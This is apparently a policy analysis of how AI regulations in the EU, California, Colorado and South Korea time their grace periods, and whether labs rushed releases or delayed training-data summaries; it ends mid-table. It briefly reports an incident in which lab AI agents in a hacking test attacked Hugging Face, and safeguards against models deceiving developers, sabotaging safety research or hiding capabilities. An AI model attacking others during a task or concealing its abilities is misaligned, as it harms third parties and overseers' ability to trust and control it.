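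The events of the autumn support early use of at least the power to demand information. OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to look cooperative after the incidents, yet the AI Office found their voluntary documents inadequate. Formal demands may not be enough either. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Officials who did not already know what to ask for would have trouble recognising an inadequate answer, which is an argument for having held the earlier talks.

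### California and GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, leaves more of the decisions to labs. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, and it prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A catastrophe is an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Each lab chooses its own safeguards, so the law mainly turns voluntary promises into legally binding ones.

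The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If delaying a launch by one day cost the lab just 2 percent of that day's revenue, the delay would be more expensive than the fine. Fines for several violations could total millions, but that is still small compared with the revenue from a successful model. A penalty would hurt the lab mostly because customers, investors and courts would learn that it had broken its word.

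The first public dispute over the law arose within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous models. It also said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

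The Midas Project argued that the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them and had therefore broken its own framework, which SB 53 now required it to follow.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

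OpenAI's position is weakest on autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI assumed the higher level of danger when it was unsure about the model's cyber abilities, but it assumed the lower level when it was unsure about autonomy, which let it release the model without further safeguards.

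No official publicly settled the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If any lab may write an ambiguous rule and then interpret it at launch, almost anything it does can count as compliance. SB 53 also gives labs a reason to promise less, because skipping a demanding test can break the law only if the lab had committed to running it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called it embarrassing for a company to fall short of a law that requires so little.

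After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly introduced safeguards against misalignment for models it uses widely inside the company. These safeguards are closely related to those in the February dispute. If there had been a ruling in February, OpenAI could have learned five months before the attack whether it was free to read its framework as it did. But this does not show that a ruling would have prevented the attack, which involved newer models and a test run without some of the usual protections.

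In September, the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had not followed its Frontier Governance Framework, which it had published in May to meet its legal duties. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI assigned no tiers in any of its major releases between then and mid-September, including GPT-6 Astra.

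OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and said the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the older framework does not include an assessment of loss of control, so according to the Midas Project, OpenAI left out the risk that had just caused it the most trouble. This allegation seems stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a safety report contains a risk tier.

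### The states respond with older laws

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told the company to preserve its records of the incident and protect employees who report wrongdoing. They also asked OpenAI to stop running the kind of hacking test that had led to the attack until it could show that it could do so safely. The letter relies on consumer-protection and data-privacy law and mentions no law written for advanced AI.

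California opened a formal investigation that month. By the end of September it had served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first to subpoena the company.

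On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it has improved safety since the summer.

The cover of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The attack was serious, but it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and the older laws let the state ask a court to order changes at the company and impose penalties. SB 53 may still be relevant, because a business that breaks another statute can be liable for unfair competition in California. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, the conduct that SB 53 was written to prevent.

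### A grace year and an unused power to fine

Labs faced different kinds of leniency in the two places.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Duties applied from | 2 August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Fines possible from | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Who sets the safety requirements | The Act, with detail in the Code | The lab, in its own framework |
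| Official contact before July 2026 | Regular private dialogues with labs | No public action under SB 53 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Commission assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic | Lawsuit against OpenAI citing older laws |

The EU told labs when the leniency would end and kept to the date. Its officials had a year to build a team and get to know the labs, which helps explain how they could send detailed questions three weeks after their powers began. In the five-regime example, a firm invests during a grace period when it believes the deadline will hold. The labs had fairly good reason to believe this one would, because the EU kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models even as it was postponing other parts of the Act.

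California's labs could in theory have faced a fine on the first day, but they had to guess how the attorney general would interpret the new law. The February dispute gave them little guidance and may even have reassured them, because the state did not visibly respond when a watchdog group made a detailed public accusation against the best-known lab. The state may have been investigating in secret, but that could not have influenced labs that did not know about it.

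The EU's announced grace year looks better than California's approach, mainly because officials used it to prepare, but it does not seem to have produced much better conduct by labs. Many labs ignored a clear EU duty to publish training summaries, and OpenAI, subject to both laws, ran the same tests under both. California gained one advantage over the EU by making labs' frameworks legally binding from January under SB 53. Outsiders could accuse a lab of breaking a rule by comparing two public documents, without waiting for an official to be allowed to act.

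### How much was the law responsible for?

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is the clearest evidence that the laws changed something. The company wrote it to meet legal requirements, and its four kinds of risk match four of the five that the Commission lists under the AI Act. Without the laws, OpenAI would probably not have published a commitment to assess loss of control in every new model. But when releasing models, it kept using the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted voluntarily before SB 53 existed. So far, the laws seem to have affected what OpenAI promised more than how it assessed its models.

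The new laws may also have led labs to report incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to a headline in Euractiv. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A better test would be whether labs now report incidents that no outsider has noticed. OpenAI allegedly refused to give California details of all its incidents, which is a discouraging sign.

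The most demanding change came after the attack, when OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. OpenAI said that the improvements took "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026). The pause looks like real investment in safety, but OpenAI faced too many pressures at once to attribute it to any one of them. OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing failure, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk under its own framework. Fifteen states had demanded that it stop some of its tests, and the Commission had gained the power to fine it. The attack alone would probably have been enough to prompt the pause, because no lab can sell AI agents to businesses for long if its agents are known to attack other companies.

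Before the attack, customers had little influence on this part of a lab's work because they cannot inspect the environment where it tests an unreleased model. The earlier models of forbearance predict that labs will neglect this kind of risk when nobody can fine them.

State officials also had influence that did not come from SB 53. In October 2025, two months before the law took effect, OpenAI was restructuring and had been negotiating with California for over a year. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) says that the state secured concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized". Like a drug company awaiting approval, OpenAI had reason to cooperate while the restructuring was pending. A year later, the Attorney General's office accused it of repeatedly putting growth ahead of safety, which suggests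 that the promise was too vague to enforce or that the state's influence weakened once the restructuring was complete.

The EU's private dialogues may still have led labs to improve tests that nobody outside has seen. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic what each had changed after the incidents, and their answers could help show whether this happened. If a lab's answer shows that it had already strengthened its test environments in late 2025 or early 2026, then the law or the lab's own caution prompted the change. If all the changes date from August 2026, the cause could have been the attack, the power to fine, or both, since the two came only weeks apart.

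## Have labs timed their releases around legal dates?

Truck buyers and e-cigarette makers rushed to beat regulatory cutoffs because products already on the market kept easier terms afterwards. The EU's AI Act set two similar cutoffs for AI labs, 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026. There is little sign that labs rushed releases to beat either date, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the first.

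### What a lab could gain by launching early

Companies with general-purpose AI models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the EU AI Act. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that this deadline still stood when the European Commission gained its power to fine. The extra time applies to the safety duties for the most advanced models as well as the paperwork. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that a lab need not retrain an older model to fix past problems where that is impossible. The lab can also leave gaps in the training-data summary if the information no longer exists, as long as it explains them.

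A lab that launched a model a day after the cutoff had to meet every obligation immediately, but missing the date had little practical effect because the European Commission could not fine anyone for another year. The Commission also promised in its *General FAQ* that, during that year, it would treat labs that had signed the Code of Practice but not yet carried out all of it as acting in good faith.

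The exemption also outlasts many models. Gupta's *GPT-5* gives 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI retires GPT-5 from its service for developers, sixteen months after launch. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 a week earlier and qualified, nearly eight months of the exemption would have gone unused.

A lab that launches a new model every four months soon has to prepare for compliance anyway, even if it releases one model before the cutoff. Suppose the staff and systems for complying cost 30 units to set up, and each model costs 2 more. Releasing one extra model before the cutoff saves 2 and postpones the 30 by four months. By contrast, a truck bought before July 2007 stayed exempt for as long as it ran.

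The second cutoff concerned content marking. The AI Act requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks, so that software can detect that AI made the content. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, and later systems needed them from their first day on the market. An earlier version of the plan would have given existing systems until February 2027, according to the law firm CMS. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties.

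A four-month grace period for one technical feature gives a lab little reason to bring a launch forward, and even less if it already has the feature. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act* page, the company automatically marks its images and audio, and businesses that build on its models can switch on marking for text. An established product such as ChatGPT may have qualified for the grace period without a new launch, because the grace period applies to systems rather than to the models inside them.

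Labs had even less to gain by releasing models before the other important dates. The Commission could fine labs from 2 August 2026 for any model covered by the Act's duties, so launching in July instead of August gave no protection. Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data, and Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) explains that it covers systems released since January 2022. SB 53 applies to a lab regardless of when it released its models.

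### When does an updated model count as a new one?

The value of the 2025 exemption depends heavily on what counts as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it general abilities. Anything the same lab later builds from that run counts as the same model, even if it is much more capable, while a new pre-training run produces a new model.

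The Commission is stricter with companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) reports that earlier drafts also applied the one-third threshold to the original lab, and that the final guidelines seem to have dropped this. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still set a different threshold.

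A lab could therefore gain more by updating an old model than by rushing out a new one. A lab already selling a model in July 2025 could keep releasing improved versions from the same pre-training run until August 2027 and have no obligations under these rules. In the example above, that would postpone the 30 by two years instead of four months. Open Future, a European think tank, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that labs might present a "4.5" or "3.1" release as an update to an exempt model.

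Anthropic's record is consistent with that warning. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, tracks which models have the training-data summary that the Act requires. It lists summaries for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, and for later Claude models. The researchers found none for Opus 4.1 or the five Claude models numbered 4.5 and 4.6, though they think all six need one. Anthropic may regard these six as updates to models it sold before the cutoff, or it may have put off the work while nobody could fine it and then started with its newest models.

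OpenAI has not used the argument for its main models. Its summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra all state that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. The line between a new model and a modification is still confusing within a single model family. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) offers only a guess that Luna might be the base for Sol. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the Commission was still assessing whether some newer models had to comply immediately.

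### The release calendar

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) gives dates for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3. OpenAI had to state the EU launch dates of its later models in its training-data summaries, and Tech Jack Solutions gives the date for Claude Opus 4.7. The remaining dates are when the labs announced the models.

| Release | Model | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) and GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 3 days after the EU exemption closed |
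| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 5 days after the EU exemption closed |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 (Google) | 1 to 2 months before California's laws applied |
| Early December 2025 | Mistral 3 (Mistral AI) | About 4 weeks before California's laws applied |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks before California's laws applied |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) and GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 weeks after California's laws applied |
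| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), restricted | Over 3 months before EU fines |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Over 3 months before EU fines |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Over 3 months before EU fines |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 month after EU fines became possible |

The launches of August 2025 are the best evidence that labs didn't rush releases to beat the legal date. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models within a week after the exemption closed. If either had cared much about getting a two-year exemption, it could probably have launched a few days sooner. However, if OpenAI built GPT-5 on a pre-training run behind one of its older products, GPT-5 was exempt anyway and OpenAI had no reason to hurry. The Dublin researchers didn't list GPT-5 among the models with summaries or among those missing one.

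GPT-5.2 came out shortly before California's laws took effect, but launching before they did gained OpenAI very little there. Claude Opus 5 may have come out just before the EU's fines took effect, since Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model is dated 23 July. That timing would not have exempted Anthropic from its main duties either.

OpenAI's four main launches in the table, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, came 126, 133 and 133 days apart. If OpenAI had been moving launches to beat legal dates, the gaps would probably be less even. The even spacing is partly due to the choice of these four, because OpenAI released other models in between. One of the four launches fell in the months just before the three legal dates, which is roughly what chance would produce, because those months make up about a fifth of the period from July 2025 to early September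 2026.

### How large a rush could anyone detect?

The Dublin researchers' lists provide a broader count, with 42 entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for models that require a summary. These were released over about fourteen months, an average of three a month. If launches happened randomly and independently at that rate, the Poisson distribution implies that a month would have seven or more about 3 percent of the time. Seven launches in the month before a cutoff would therefore be suspicious.

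A real rush could easily produce fewer than seven launches in a month. If labs raised their launches by 30 percent before a legal date, about as much as the 2007 rush raised truck sales, the chance of seven or more that month would be only 10 percent. Even if they doubled their launches, the chance would be 39 percent. Labs also tend to release several versions of a model together, so busy months are more common than the formula implies, which makes seven launches weaker evidence of a rush.

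The lists give no launch dates and leave out models that were already exempt in August 2025, so they cannot show whether labs rushed to release models in July of that year. The main reasons to doubt that they did are that labs had little to gain from rushing and that prominent models missed the cutoff.

### The paperwork followed the fines

Legal dates had a much clearer effect on when OpenAI published its training-data summaries. A lab has to publish the summary by the time its model goes on sale in the EU. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's launch. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, about three months late. Both are marked as first versions and came out in the last week before the Commission could fine anyone. The summary for OpenAI's next major model, *Public Summary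 of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was on time, dated 2 September, the day before launch.

Other labs seem to have waited too. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March, although small open-source developers had written good ones. By 7 August the Dublin researchers had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. On these summaries, OpenAI behaved much as the firm in the five-regime example does under a believable deadline.

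Open Future suggested in December 2025 that each lab was waiting for another to publish the first full summary. Labs would have reason to wait if the first to reveal its sources became the easiest to sue. The fines ended the wait but did not get labs to reveal much. Under the official template, labs are supposed to list the main websites from which they collected data, but OpenAI lists only categories in its summaries, such as "legal and government resources".

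### Models that labs held back

Some labs have responded to European law by keeping products out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main worry was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data, so the decision is weak evidence about the AI Act's effect.

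Europe's difficulty in getting access to Mythos probably had a different cause, though the case looks similar. Anthropic released the model in April 2026 only to selected organisations, because people could use its skill at finding software flaws to attack computer systems. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that these were mostly American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, along with government agencies. In May, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Digital Today reports that Anthropic later decided to give the EU access.

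A lab might hope to avoid the AI Act by keeping a model out of Europe. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it unclear whether the Act covers a model that nobody in the EU can use, even if someone elsewhere uses it to attack European systems. But Anthropic restricted Mythos in America too, and has since published the EU training summary for it, so the danger of misuse explains the restriction better than the law does. Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos because offering a large model to everyone takes a great deal of computing power.

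No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back, and the company lost sales because it did. This counts against the idea that labs always launch as soon as they can. Anthropic was still competing, though, and released Opus 4.7 to the public the same month, after training it to be less capable of cyberattacks.

American export controls had a more direct effect on availability and, unlike the AI Act, gave Anthropic no year-long grace period before enforcement. According to Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 5, quoted in Willison (2026), the company suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models on 12 June 2026 to comply with the controls. The government lifted them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

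### Are labs racing each other?

Rivals seem to influence launch dates more than the law does, but the public evidence for this is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out a week apart in April 2026, more than three months before the next legal date. The companies may have been trying to upstage each other, but if each launched about fifteen models on random working days over fourteen months, they would share at least two launch days about one time in six.

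Computing capacity and money could also explain when labs release models. A lab has to reserve chips months before a large pre-training run, so when a model is ready depends partly on decisions made long before the lab knew its rivals' plans. Competition may then move the launch by only days or weeks. A lab that needs to raise money also has reason to show investors a leading model, whatever other labs are doing. Outsiders cannot easily separate these motives.

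Testing time may be more revealing than launch dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some safety testers' time from months to days, and people familiar with the work blamed competition. The report came almost four months before the EU exemption closed.

OpenAI's training summaries list when the company collected the newest training data for its more recent models, which allows a rough check on how long it tested them before launch. A lab cannot test the final version of a model until training ends, so that testing cannot have taken longer than the time between collecting the newest data and the launch.

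| Model | Newest training data | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | At least 102 days |
| GPT-5.5 | February 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 54 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 28 days |

OpenAI therefore had at most four weeks to test the finished version of GPT-6 Astra, the model it rated most dangerous for cyberattacks. The gap fell by nearly three-quarters in nine months, and the shortest gap came after fines became possible. OpenAI may have tested earlier versions for much longer, added only a little data at the end, or used AI to run its tests faster. The trend still fits the race model, and it doesn't suggest that the threat of fines gave testers more time.

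Labs have also made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

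Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful labs stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The race model supports this argument, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models, and it weakens if every lab uses it.

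The law may have influenced this decision too. SB 53 gives labs a reason to promise less, and Anthropic dropped the commitments less than two months after it took effect. But the company cited competition as its reason, and there is no public evidence that SB 53 affected the decision.

Labs appear to set launch dates and testing periods in response to competitors, and to consider the law mainly when deciding what to put in writing and when to publish it. Legal dates could affect launches more if meeting a cutoff brought a larger benefit, such as a permanent exemption from expensive outside testing for existing models. The EU's exemption for older models ends on 2 August 2027, when any lab still selling updates to a 2025 model will have to comply or withdraw them. If labs retire many of those models that summer, that would be stronger evidence than any launch so far that a legal date had affected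 their products.

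## Which forms of leniency bring safety work forward?

Labs have so far paid attention to dates set in law mainly when deciding what to publish. A regulator that wants more than paperwork from a grace period therefore has to decide when the leniency ends, whether products already on sale stay exempt, what a company must do to qualify, what it must report in the meantime, and how to treat a company that keeps breaking the rule.

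### An end date that companies believe

The firm in the five-regime example invested ahead of a deadline it believed in and ignored one it doubted. OpenAI's last-minute training summaries and the e-cigarette makers' missing applications fit that pattern.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The Digital Omnibus, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not defer the duties for general-purpose models, so the delay helps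 labs only where they also sell high-risk systems.

The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), had a movable date. The high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with the two dates above as the latest possible. Legislators kept only the latest dates. A movable date spares companies from complying before they know what a rule requires, but it also gives them a reason to slow down the standards, which they help to write. The risk with a fixed date is that the standards may be late again. The law's preamble says the Commission should have the supporting documents ready "in due time", but gives no date.

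Colorado has twice delayed the start of its AI regulation. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, was due to take effect in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April. In May the state replaced the Act with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that by October business groups were objecting to that date too.

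The attorney general has responded by informally promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects that the promise does not bind future decisions or define such violations. The objection is sound, because companies cannot plan around leniency of unknown length, and careless ones may assume that it will last.

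South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. It left the end date of this grace period open, but companies still had to work out what the law required of them because it was already in force. By late September, the government's help desk had received 461 online questions, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content, and 117 were about which systems count as "high-impact". Companies were still confused even though detailed guidelines already existed.

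Those questions are a reason to start a rule on time and suspend only the fines. A government that postpones the whole rule may also postpone the questions and face them just before the new date. But South Korea has yet to answer them. Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that officials are revising the high-impact guidelines and aim to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest. Fines could also begin in January, so a late revision would put pressure on the government to extend the leniency.

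### Products already on sale

The Digital Omnibus exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements take effect. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, until it significantly changes the design.

This gives companies a stronger reason to launch early than the exemption for general-purpose models did, because that exemption lasts only two years and this one has no end date for an unchanged system. A company selling software to screen job applicants could gain a great deal by finding one customer before 2 December 2027. It would then have a reason to avoid major improvements, like a medical device maker with an old certificate. However, many AI products change so often that they may soon lose the exemption. If launches of hiring and lending software cluster in the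 autumn of 2027, that would be better evidence of an AI cutoff rush than anything labs have done so far.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* avoids the problem by applying to decisions that companies make on or after 1 January 2027, however old the software behind them. A company therefore can't avoid the law by launching its software before that date. A rule for labs could work the same way if it covered every model that a lab still offers or uses, regardless of launch date.

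### Relief that companies have to earn

The EU's 2023 extension for medical devices and the 2022 reform of early drug approvals both tied relief to work a company had already begun.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would make companies apply for leniency. A company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify a federal rule that held back its AI product. The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years. The application would have to describe the product's risks and how the company planned to control them. If the agency responsible for the rule missed its deadline to reply, the science office could presume that the agency did not object.

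A company would therefore get relief for a plan, before doing any of the safety work. The presumption of consent would also favour applicants most where agencies were short of staff. Supporters can fairly answer that some federal rules predate AI and make little sense for it, and that a trial with one company is an easy way to find out. But ten years is much longer than a trial needs, and longer than any current model is likely to stay on sale. The bill would barely change the main safety duties on American labs, because those come from state laws.

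Governments could instead reward safety work that a lab has already done. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and a charter that would give labs with strong safety records simpler compliance procedures and priority in government contracts. One of Arbel's precedents is an American workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. The figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because safe workplaces are the most likely to join. Arbel also concedes that officials would struggle to distinguish safety research from ordinary improvements to a model, because many safety scores rise as models become more capable.

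A regulator also has to decide what companies must report during a period of leniency. Private talks like the AI Office's dialogues inform officials but not the public. Reports of serious incidents are a good first requirement, because a lab can write one before anyone has settled what counts as adequate testing. CSIS notes that California and the EU's Code of Practice vary the reporting deadline by severity, unlike New York's single 72-hour limit.

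Colorado's law gives most companies 60 days to fix a breach after receiving notice. From January 2028, the attorney general must tell legislators each year how many of these cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to fix the breach in time. Like California's success rate, these figures will cover only companies that received a notice.

### Tougher treatment for repeat offenders

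In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators should begin with persuasion and get tougher only with companies that do not respond. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom with advice or a warning, some go on to fines, and a few reach the top, where a company can lose its licence. Regulators ease off when a company starts complying.

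Their argument depends on companies having different motives. Punishing a company that wants to comply can make it resentful and less open, whereas a company that has no intention of complying will treat persuasion as extra time without penalties. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which kind it faces, because it can see how the company responds. But persuasion works on reluctant companies only if they believe the regulator will escalate to harsher penalties.

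The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how a regulator with few inspectors and low fines can get more compliance by tracking firms' compliance records. Suppose complying costs a firm 30 a year, the maximum fine is 100, and the regulator can inspect each firm about once every twelve years. If it inspects at random, a firm that breaks the rule expects to pay only about 8 a year in fines, so no firm complies.

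Now suppose the regulator inspects firms on a clean list once every twenty years on average. When it catches a firm breaking the rule, it moves the firm to a bad list and inspects it once every four years on average until it passes. A firm on the bad list that kept breaking the rule would pay an average of 25 a year indefinitely. If it complies instead, it pays 30 a year for about four years and then returns to the clean list, where breaking the rule costs only 5 a year on average. The firm therefore complies while on the bad list, even though 30 is more than 25. Firms now comply about a sixth of the time, and the regulator makes no more inspections than before.

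Firms still cheat whenever their records are clean, though. That may be tolerable when the violation is a late document, but this kind of leniency is a poor way to prevent an accident that could be catastrophic the first time it happens. Moving slowly up the enforcement pyramid has the same drawback during a capability surge, because a lab may have replaced its model before the regulator sends a second warning.

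The best evidence that escalation works comes from American air pollution regulation. The EPA puts factories with serious or repeated violations on a priority list, where they face closer scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny*, a 2020 study by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, models when factories invest in pollution controls. It estimates that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same amount in fines. Being on the list was itself costly to most factories. The estimate depends on the model, and pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI, but even half the estimated effect would matter.

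In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the EPA to look for, report and fix their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were less likely to keep it. Those that volunteered without a threat may simply have been more willing to improve, but the finding about surveillance suggests that self-policing also needs inspectors.

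Labs' safety frameworks resemble these promises, and inspectors rarely check them. Arbel recalls that OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but the team ended up with 1 to 2 percent. Nobody outside the company was responsible for checking whether it kept the commitment.

Several laws now treat repeated breaches more harshly. Colorado's attorney general does not have to offer a cure period to a company that breaks the law knowingly or repeatedly. California's guaranteed cure period gave companies an incentive to wait for a notice, and Colorado's rule weakens that incentive. Crenshaw wants "repeated" to mean systemic or uncorrected breaches, so that a company does not lose the protection over isolated errors. But under that definition, a company that fixed each breach only when caught might never count as a repeat offender.

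New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab earning $55 million a day would earn $3 million in under an hour and a half. South Korea's amended data protection law is much tougher than its AI law. CyberEyeQ's *South Korea PIPA Takes Effect* (2026) reports that fines are usually limited to 3 percent of annual turnover, rising to 10 percent for cases such as a second serious violation within three years or defiance of an order. For the same lab, a 10 percent fine would be about $2 billion.

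### Six policies compared

Illinois' SB 315 requires large labs to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The gap gives auditors time to hire people and work out what to check, and a framework written in 2027 gives them something to check the lab against.

| Policy | When the leniency ends | Existing products | What a company must do to get it | Duties in the meantime |
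|---|---|---|---|---|
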